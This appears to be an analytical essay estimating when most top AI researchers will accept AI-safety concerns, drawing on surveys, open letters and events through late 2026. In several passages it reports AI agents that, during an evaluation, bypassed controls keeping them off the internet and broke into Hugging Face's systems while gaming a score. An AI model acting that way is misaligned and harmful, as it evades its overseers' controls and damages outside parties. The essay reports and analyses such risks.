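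In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two years earlier, Ethan Perez had looked through the 100 most-cited researchers in the field for Ought's competition and recognised only one as probably sympathetic to safety concerns. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the people and the standards differ, and one person's recognition is a rough measure of the opinions researchers express publicly. But the difference is so large that many researchers were probably more worried than they appeared.

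A preference cascade can reveal only concern that researchers already have. If everyone in natural language processing had spoken honestly in 2022, the public would have learned that a large minority, but not a majority, took catastrophe seriously. Passing Shah's third test also requires more than thinking a catastrophe plausible. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, so the 36% may well be higher now.

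AI researchers also differ from the Iranians of 1977 in that surveys have repeatedly reported their private opinions. Kuran notes that evidence that many people are hiding their views can itself start a cascade, by convincing them that more people agree with them than they thought. ESPAI has supplied such evidence since 2016, and journalists have reported its extinction figures many times. If a large majority of researchers had been hiding their concern until they learned that others shared it, one of these reports might have been enough to start a cascade. None did, which is some evidence against such a majority, though researchers may have dismissed the figures as a product of the survey's wording.

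Researchers can also conceal scepticism about safety concerns. At a company whose leaders warn about superintelligence, a sceptic may find it easier to pretend to agree. Kuran makes a similar point about successful revolutions, whose new supporters include people who privately preferred the old order. As more researchers voice concern, a growing proportion of them may not privately share it.

### What a cascade would do to Shah's fraction

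Shah's question is about what researchers believe, and he imagined finding out in individual conversations. A pure preference cascade changes what people say publicly, so most of it would not show up in his measurement.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 top AGI-related researchers, 400 understand the concerns, and 300 of those also agree with them, but only 100 say so publicly. Then a cascade begins. The other 200 speak up, and 250 more researchers join them because endorsing the concerns has become respectable. Public endorsements rise from 100 to 550, and newspapers report that most leading researchers want superintelligence to wait. Shah repeats his interviews and still finds that 30% of researchers both understand the concerns and agree with them.

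In practice the fraction would probably move a little. Some researchers might hide their views even from Shah, who now works for one of the largest AI companies. If 30 of the 300 hid their views before the cascade and none did afterwards, his measurement would rise from 27% to 30%. Others might exaggerate their concern to please a safety researcher, and the cascade could make this more common. A careful interviewer would catch many of them by asking what the concerns are.

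An information cascade would move the fraction further, because it changes what researchers privately believe. If the number who agree among the 400 who understand the concerns rises from 300 to 380, the fraction becomes 38%. Hundreds of the other 600 may also come to agree that superintelligence should wait, but they don't count until they can explain why. If 95% of those who understand the concerns agree with them, 527 researchers would have to understand them to produce a majority, so another 127 would have to study them.

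Shah estimates that this would take each of them only about an hour of reading, and a cascade might give them a reason to do it. If Jacob Pfau was right that prominent researchers read about safety because people keep asking them about it, many more would read about it after a cascade. Kuran adds in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that people who conceal their preferences also conceal the knowledge behind them, so worried researchers who start to speak may explain arguments that their colleagues have never heard.

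But an information cascade also weakens the incentive to study, because people can copy others instead of working out the answer themselves. A researcher who hears that all the leading figures agree may see no need to learn about instrumental convergence. How much researchers learn depends on whether they expect to have to defend the view. Surveying experts before and after a public shift with Severin Field's question about which safety concepts they have heard of would be a better guide to Shah's fraction than counting signatures on an open letter.

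## What could keep a majority from forming?

A cascade can only spread among researchers who are open to the concerns, and many may not be. Some have never had to think about them, and others dismiss talk of catastrophe before hearing the details. Researchers may also have a stake in not being convinced, or know the arguments and reject them. Even without a loss of funding, these obstacles could keep acceptance below half for a long time.

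### Researchers who never meet the problem

Ethan Perez, who won Ought's 2020 competition, argued that opinion depended heavily on subfield. In his experience, researchers who thought a lot about reinforcement learning or decision-making in general were much more likely to agree with safety concerns, and many scientists at DeepMind and OpenAI agreed with them. Among researchers in natural language processing, he found almost no understanding of the concerns, let alone agreement. A reinforcement learning system picks actions that raise a score, so it's easy to imagine it doing so in a way nobody wanted. A typical language model of 2020 learned to predict the next word, which made the same problem harder to imagine.

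Perez expected more than half of AGI-related researchers to keep working outside reinforcement learning. He thought it would take a striking demonstration to persuade them, preferably with the kind of system they worked on. He expected such demonstrations only within about five years of AGI, before or after, so he thought Shah should move his whole forecast about five years later. He also warned that NeurIPS and ICML attract many reinforcement learning researchers, so surveys of their authors would overstate agreement. ESPAI has since added other venues, but none specialises in language or vision, so the warning still applies.

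Shah had not considered this point and lowered his probability for the next five to ten years. He rejected the five-year shift because he expected the field to learn which subfields mattered for AGI, and he expected safety researchers to fit their arguments to those subfields.

Since then, much of the boundary between the two groups has disappeared. Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning, using human ratings and tasks that a computer can check, and turn them into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The demonstrations have also moved to language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, during a security evaluation in July 2026, bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CyberScoop,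 OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. This is close to what Perez had in mind when he described a language system misbehaving in a way that language researchers can recognise.

How much this helps depends on why opinion varied by subfield. Suppose 40% of top researchers work on reinforcement learning and 60% of them accept the concerns, as do 10% of everyone else. The overall share is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If another 40% take up reinforcement learning and come to accept the concerns at the same rate, the share rises to 50%. But if they keep their opinions, it stays at 30%. DeepMind and OpenAI tended to attract people who already took AGI seriously, so some of the pattern Perez saw probably came from who chose to work there. His argument is much weaker than it was in 2020, but the merger of the subfields doesn't guarantee a majority.

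### Rules of thumb against claims of catastrophe

Nobody can investigate every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve their time. In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger collected eight that count against the idea of an AI takeover. He suggested that many machine learning researchers had never seriously considered the idea, and that on some level they might be right not to. Some of the rules have weakened more than others since then.

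| Rule of thumb | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders are worried | False, and Krueger knew it was false when he wrote the list |
| Alarm about new technology is usually mistaken | Still has most of its force |
| Nobody can say how it would happen | Weaker, though accounts of a full takeover remain speculative |
| The idea comes from science fiction | Historically wrong, but critics still use it |
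| Nobody can test it | Researchers can test for misbehaviour, but not for extinction |
| The prediction is too extreme | Still has most of its force |
| The systems I train are stupid | Much weaker |
| It is too far off | Weaker, since researchers' own forecasts have moved closer |

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the takeover scenario a persistent trope of science fiction. In the comments on Krueger's list, a senior safety researcher complained that some of the rules were deliberate strawmen and that mocking sceptics made discussion harder. Another comment, apparently by Shah, said that six of the eight rules, all except those about outsiders and science fiction, were quite compelling even to someone who knew the arguments. If a safety researcher finds those six persuasive, it is no surprise that people with less reason to be interested look no further.

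*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* gives a better version of the argument. Human life has improved fairly steadily through wars, plagues and depressions, which is a reason to expect the improvement to continue. A good theory of why AI is dangerous is a reason to expect the opposite, but many good theories have failed in ways their supporters didn't foresee. But no civilisation can look back on its own extinction, so a record without one is less reassuring than it seems.

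A commenter on the same post replied that such rules are reasonable for a first look at a field, but that someone who has studied the arguments should either find a specific flaw or move towards accepting them. That seems logically right to me, but it doesn't lead anyone to study the arguments.

A filter of this kind mainly keeps researchers from understanding the concerns, and Shah already considered lack of understanding a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Its effect also depends on who is speaking. Krueger thought that researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, and many more respected people make the case now than when he wrote.

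### Money, careers and competition

Accepting the concerns can put researchers' money at risk. Kornbluh (2026) wrote in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic could go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. Accepting the concerns can also threaten researchers' self-respect. One commenter on Krueger's list pointed out that AI research gives people their income, their status and much of the meaning in their lives. If they accept that the work is dangerous, they have to give it up or stop thinking of themselves as good, and dismissing the arguments is easier than either.

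That is a plausible account of how incentives could change beliefs, but the commenter offered no data, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI researchers. The best evidence comes from other settings. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students the evidence from a real accident lawsuit, assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and paid them for correctly guessing the judge's award. Students on the plaintiff's side guessed about $18,500 higher than their opponents if they learned their side before reading the evidence, but only about $7,000 higher if they learned it afterwards. A stake can therefore change what people honestly believe, even when they are paid to be accurate. If the result carries over, researchers who join a company before studying the safety arguments will be harder to persuade than those who study them first.

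Incentives don't all push towards complacency, however. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, says company chiefs have a vested interest in exaggerating the power of their products. An employee with shares has a reason to believe AI will be extremely powerful, which makes safety concerns more credible, but also a reason to believe it will be safe enough to sell, which makes them less credible. LeCun has a stake of his own as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's models.

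Some people with a lot to lose voice concern anyway. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to leave its "default path". High pay evidently doesn't rule out accepting safety concerns, but we can't infer from a few prominent cases how many quieter colleagues it has kept from being convinced.

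Competition also makes the third test harder. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* lists three motives for the race: the belief that the first company with a self-improving model will stay ahead for good, distrust between company leaders, and fear of China. A researcher who shares these motives may think that everyone ought to wait but that their own company must keep going. Shah's interviewer would have to find out whether the researcher means everyone or their own company by "we".

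### Researchers who know the arguments and reject them

More reading won't persuade researchers who already understand the safety concerns and reject them. If 40% of those who understand the concerns reject them, about 83% of top researchers have to understand them before a majority accepts them. No majority can form if more than half of those who understand the concerns reject them, even if every top researcher understands them.

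LeCun is probably the most famous of them. He told Axios that fears of extinction are wrong and "extremely destructive", that today's systems are still not very good at reasoning, and that AI researchers have long expected human-level machines too soon. His point about reasoning looks weaker than it did in May 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that, according to Mint, include claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, though the proofs may contain errors.

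LeCun's case doesn't depend on AGI being distant, though. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thought human-level AI possible within five to ten years, probably with a different design. He expects those systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction. He compares the task to making aircraft safe, and sees safety as an ordinary part of design. TVW quotes him as worrying most about centralised control of AI, because it would shape all the information people receive. Nobody has yet built guardrails that hold against a system much more capable than its designers, but LeCun could agree and still expect engineers to solve the problem along the way. His answer on the third test might therefore depend on how hard the interviewer pressed him.

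The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to build products, reorganise their work and adapt the rules. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people to remain in control without needing technical breakthroughs. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

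*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) doesn't apply the argument about slow adoption to every danger, because it accepts that an attacker can use a new capability at once. But it argues that governments probably couldn't keep such capabilities from spreading. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable bottleneck and rivals can catch up within months. The paper favors using that time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

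They also don't think the worry is foolish. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and is glad that people study them. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, given at a major machine learning conference in July 2026, he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself, and that researchers should take this possibility seriously.

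The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, answers them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is close to meaningless, and that people can control such systems without aligning them. Part of this dispute should become easier to settle as AI does more AI research. Kornbluh reports that METR, which measures AI capabilities, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Doubling the pace is a large change, but it isn't obviously the discontinuity Narayanan described.

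Researchers can also expect rapid progress without expecting it to lead to general superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects language models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, which he thinks will make experiments much easier to run. He doesn't expect this to change the nature of the models dramatically.

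Even a researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible can pass Shah's third test by agreeing that nobody should build it before solving the safety problems, and gives up nothing by agreeing. Other sceptics will refuse to answer a question whose premise they reject. The number of informed sceptics who count as a "no" therefore depends partly on the interviewer.

### Does hearing the arguments change minds?

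Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that exposure to safety arguments does much to change minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which compares their views with a scenario of much faster progress, they argue that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provided a small test of exposure. It lasted about an hour, roughly the reading time Shah thought a researcher would need. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

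*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
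|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An hour of exposure could move many top AI researchers if most of them resemble the newcomers, but it could do nothing or backfire if they resemble the self-described experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

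The result for experts is very uncertain, since the 20% who moved down were only two of ten people. If experts who change their answer are equally likely to move either way, there is a 25% chance that both would move down. The lack of upward movement could also be chance, since if experts moved up at the same 22% rate as the next most familiar group, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Most experts had presumably heard the arguments before, so it is unsurprising that eight didn't change their answer.

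The audience was also very different from the field. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% or 10% in ESPAI. About half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The "experts" among them chose that label themselves and weren't necessarily AI researchers. The pattern also runs against Field's survey, in which the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned, probably because few unconcerned newcomers would spend an evening at such a talk. The survey didn't test understanding or ask whether superintelligence should wait, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The result shows that an hour can change the views of interested newcomers, which mildly supports a forecast of rapid change, but it is little evidence about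 sceptical researchers.

### Success could remove the concern

Successful safety research could also keep a majority from forming, because anyone who thinks every concern is solved fails Shah's third test. Suppose that 800 of 1,200 top AGI-related researchers understand the concerns and 620 of those, or 52% of the total, agree that superintelligence should wait. If new safety methods then convince 60 of the 620 that nothing important remains unsolved, the share falls to 47% without anyone becoming less careful.

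There are early signs of such optimism. Fortune (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI, had become more hopeful about a technical solution by January 2026. But he didn't think a technical solution would be enough, because people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons. That worry might not count as one of the safety community's unsolved technical problems, so a researcher who had only that worry could still fail the third test.

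Solving only some safety problems would do little to keep a majority from forming, because a researcher who thinks that reward gaming is solved but goal misgeneralization is not still counts toward the majority. If 70% of researchers thought each of four concerns was solved, and their opinions on the four were independent, only 24% would think all four were solved. The real figure would be higher because the opinions would be correlated, but OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident makes it hard to argue that the field is close to solving them all. Shah's question is about the first year in which the share reaches one half, so safety methods that convinced researchers after that year would not change the answer.

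## Did the events of 2023 and 2026 change researchers' minds?

Two episodes since 2020 allow a rough test of Shah's model, in which a warning shot alarms influential people and their concern spreads through the field over 1 to 10 years. In the spring of 2023, two of the best-known scientists in AI said publicly that they had changed their minds, and the heads of several leading companies signed a statement about extinction. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand company employees asked for the means to slow AI down. A forecaster needs to know what these people thought beforehand to tell whether opinion changed, because a researcher who repeats an old view to a bigger audience does not change Shah's fraction.

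### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training stronger systems for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed it, but no leading company stopped.

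Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, left Google in early May 2023. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks and had previously believed general AI was decades away. Bengio shortened his forecast too, from decades or longer to between 5 and 20 years. These are the clearest changes of mind in either episode, but they were largely about timing. Bengio had publicly debated instrumental convergence in 2019, so he already knew at least one of Shah's three concerns. He might also have passed the third test then, since it is easy to agree that superintelligence should wait when it seems a lifetime away.

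The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. In one sentence, its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Someone trying to start a preference cascade would take a similar approach. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, and the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concern only in private.

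That description doesn't fit the most famous signatories very well. They had raised concerns years earlier, and the statement gave them a respectable way to do so again together. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

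The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that the two most-cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio, signed the statement and that nobody from Meta's leadership did. Sceptics suspected the company chiefs who signed of advertising, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable for people who sell AI, but it hardly applies to Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, or to the professors who signed.

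### Did ChatGPT or the statement move opinion?

People who work on AI safety still disagree about what caused the change in the public conversation. Some credit ChatGPT, which anybody could try and which showed how capable AI had become. On this view, people in 2023 were responding to evidence, so that year provides little evidence about whether a few brave statements can shift opinion, unless someone can show that the letters themselves changed the conversation.

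A comment on the LessWrong post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* argues that ChatGPT made it acceptable to say AI could be very capable, and that the statement made it acceptable to talk about extinction from AI. The commenter almost always shows the statement and some of the signatories' names when speaking to officials and business leaders. This is evidence that the statement helps persuade people who defer to experts, but not that it persuaded the experts themselves.

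Both sides are mainly talking about politicians and the public. For researchers, we can compare two rounds of ESPAI, one a few months before ChatGPT and the next a few months after the statement. The median probability of extinction was 5% both times, while the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. Researchers had evidently noticed what the new systems could do. If many had also taken their view of the danger from Hinton or the statement, the median should have risen.

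A preference cascade would not have changed the 5% figure, since people who hide a concern from colleagues can still report it in an anonymous survey. So the two explanations are compatible, with demonstrated capability changing what researchers expected and the statement perhaps changing what they felt able to say. The survey evidence counts mainly against a third possibility, that thousands of researchers changed their beliefs because famous colleagues had. That evidence is rough, because so many answers cluster at 5% and 10%.

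The events of 2023 only partly fit Shah's model. ChatGPT was an odd warning shot because it showed ability without doing visible harm, but Shah had allowed for demonstrations that had little to do with the real reasons for worry. Two very influential people then changed their minds within six months. In the model, their concern should next spread through the field, but this barely happened in the following two years. Ten years from ChatGPT is late 2032, so a slow spread could still fit the model.

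### The quiet years and the superintelligence statement

Public attention soon moved on. In an article carried in Greek by Insider.gr, Bloomberg wrote that the "doomers", who predict an AI catastrophe, seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. AI systems showed some worrying tendencies, but people were mostly interested in AI's effect on the economy. Researchers who left over safety reached fairly small audiences. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

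In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another open letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The letter comes closer to Shah's third test than any other open letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, but Altman and Amodei, who had signed in 2023, did not.

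Their absence could mean that company leaders accept a warning about extinction more readily than a demand to wait. But a researcher can pass Shah's third test without supporting the ban the letter asked for, so the letter is good evidence only about the researchers who signed it.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. The break-in fits Shah's idea of a warning shot much better than ChatGPT does. It did limited harm, and it was an example of reward gaming, one of his three concerns, because the agents were trying to score higher on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to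 give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary and did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

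| Statement | What its signatories asked for | How close it comes to Shah's third test |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months or more without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Different, because the pause was temporary and covered systems far short of superintelligence |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Weaker, because nobody has to wait |
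| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until superintelligence is reliably safe and controllable | Very close, but adds a ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down if necessary | Weaker, because it asks only for the option to wait |

The incident probably wasn't the main cause of the July letter. The letter doesn't mention it, and the organisers had probably started earlier, since collecting more than a thousand names at rival companies in a week would have been hard. Open letters were already popular that month. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes one from 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, in which over 200 economists, AI researchers and others urged governments to prepare for the economic effects of AI. An AI researcher could sign this earlier letter without any view on superintelligence.

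Signing the July letter also took less courage than it might seem. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Clark's *Import AI 467* reports that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. An employee whose boss has signed risks very little by signing too, and may even feel some pressure to.

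### A resignation and the people who backed it

The strongest statements came in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

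Coxon is more relevant to Shah's question than most people who have resigned in protest, because he helped build the models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Safety researchers would have to win over people who do this kind of work to form a majority. But a resignation is only evidence of what someone believes when they leave, and it doesn't show when they formed that view.

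The colleagues who supported him were mostly safety researchers already. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also work on safety there, endorsed Coxon's account. So did Paul Christiano, who invented much of the method companies use to train chatbots on human ratings. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) calls Christiano a longstanding believer in the danger.

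On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that he repeated the call at a conference three days later, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the industry to "run as fast as you can".

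| Who | Position in autumn 2026 | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The companies are gambling with people's lives | Three years of pretraining research; earlier views unclear |
| Pachocki | Companies can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Harder to establish |
| Hubinger | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Lead author in 2019 of the paper that made inner alignment widely known |
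| Christiano | 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years | Put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023 |
| Amodei | The industry should slow down | Safety research since 2016; signed the 2023 statement |

Christiano's two estimates show how a warning can become much more urgent without a large change in belief. If about two-thirds of the 22% now falls within three years, his overall estimate may not have changed. In Shah's fraction, only Coxon and Pachocki might have changed from "no" to "yes", and Pachocki may have been a "yes" all along. An interviewer would want to ask Pachocki about keeping his job at a company that released a major new model that same week. Keeping it is compatible with the third test, provided that he would stop before superintelligence.

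At the end of September, more than 20 people published a paper on what would happen if automated AI research led to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, names Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the authors. The group wanted governments to require reports on automated research, find ways to restrain sudden acceleration, and prepare for it in case restraint fails. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

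The authors treat an intelligence explosion as uncertain, and say that a shortage of computing hardware or diminishing returns to research could prevent it. They give as much space to the misuse of AI and the concentration of power as to loss of control. They agreed on more detail than a one-sentence statement contains, and people who can co-write such a paper very likely understand the concerns. But four of the authors, Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, had been warning about AI for years.

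### October to December 2026

The warnings continued through the autumn. In October Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking AI, told a conference that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). In November Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto organised by Hinton. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Christiano considered an AI takeover about as likely as not if companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes.

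Hinton found it terrifying that Christiano thought this could happen within 18 months, and said he would pass the message on to a group of government leaders. An information cascade can start this way, even among people well qualified to judge for themselves. Officials who hear the warning from both Christiano and Hinton might count two independent opinions about the timing, although Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate.

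Meta's public position changed because different people now speak for it. Its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, joined the warnings in November 2026. Common Dreams says that he was implicitly reacting to a mathematician's claim to have used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Wang joined Meta only in 2025, a few months after he published a strategy for superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known sceptic in 2023, has since left the company and still considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown, as TVW reports.

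According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay around the start of December, listing five things he thought AI legislation should include. In November, Zvi had reported in *AI #195* that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes it hard to accuse Coxon of hyping the company for money, but it isn't evidence about the motives of employees who kept their shares.

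### Did academics follow?

Professors took the lead in 2023, and the heads of companies signed alongside them. Bengio and Russell were academics, and Hinton had ties to both academia and industry. In 2026 company staff led, and academics could not sign the July letter. This change matters because Jacob Pfau had assumed in 2020 that industry was less concerned than academia.

The Cybernews poll of 103 published researchers in early October comes closest to measuring whether the wider field followed. Playtech reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% ruled it out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) concludes from what appears to be the same survey that unease is no longer confined to a small group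 of campaigners.

But nobody asked the same people these questions in June, so the poll can't show that unease grew over the summer. Calling a danger plausible is also a weak claim, and nearly half of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, compared with about 29% who expected it to be bad.

In November the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that they were divided. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number. The mathematicians may have been reacting to AI systems' mathematical results that autumn,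 but this is a guess. The newspaper chose the 50 people, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

According to Tatar-inform's *Ученые сочли опасения об угрозе ИИ для человечества преувеличенными*, The New York Times also found that many leading researchers consider fears of human extinction greatly exaggerated, although they accept that AI carries some risks. Neither this report nor the Nordic poll shows what share of the field holds each view, but they make it unlikely that academics had reached anything like a consensus by the end of 2026.

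### How many of Shah's 2,000 have signed?

The number of names on the July letter overstates how close a majority is. Clark counted about 1,337, more than half of 2,000, but many signatories are not researchers, and many of the researchers are too junior to be among the 1,000 best paid in industry.

Suppose that 70% of the signatories, or about 936, are researchers. The intelligence explosion paper puts the number of people who develop the most advanced models at a few thousand. If it is 4,000, about 23% of them signed. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that Shah's group contains 800 AGI-related researchers from industry and 400 from academia, and that all 800 work at these companies. At the same rate, 187 of the 800 would have signed, or 16% of the whole group.

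Senior researchers may have signed more often, since the list includes several chief scientists and company founders. Doubling their rate gives 374 people, or 31%. If another 100 of the academics signed the statements of 2023 or 2025, the total rises to 40%. By comparison, if a third of the first 350 signatories in 2023 were on Shah's list, they were about 10% of the 1,200 people on it.

These figures depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The 936 researchers could include all 800 industry researchers on Shah's list or only a few dozen of them. Adding up the signatories of different letters also counts some people twice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, and the computer scientist Dawn Song signed in both 2023 and 2026. Willison (2026) lists Ilya Sutskever, who also signed in 2023, among the July signatories.

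Signatures give a firm lower bound on acceptance only if everyone who signed passes both of Shah's tests, and some might not. Laura Weidinger's comment on the letter began "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and asked for assurances on governance, safety and the public interest. She may well understand instrumental convergence and want superintelligence to wait, but someone could sign for the reasons she gave without understanding the first or wanting the second. If 60% of the 374 pass both tests, the 31% falls to 19%.

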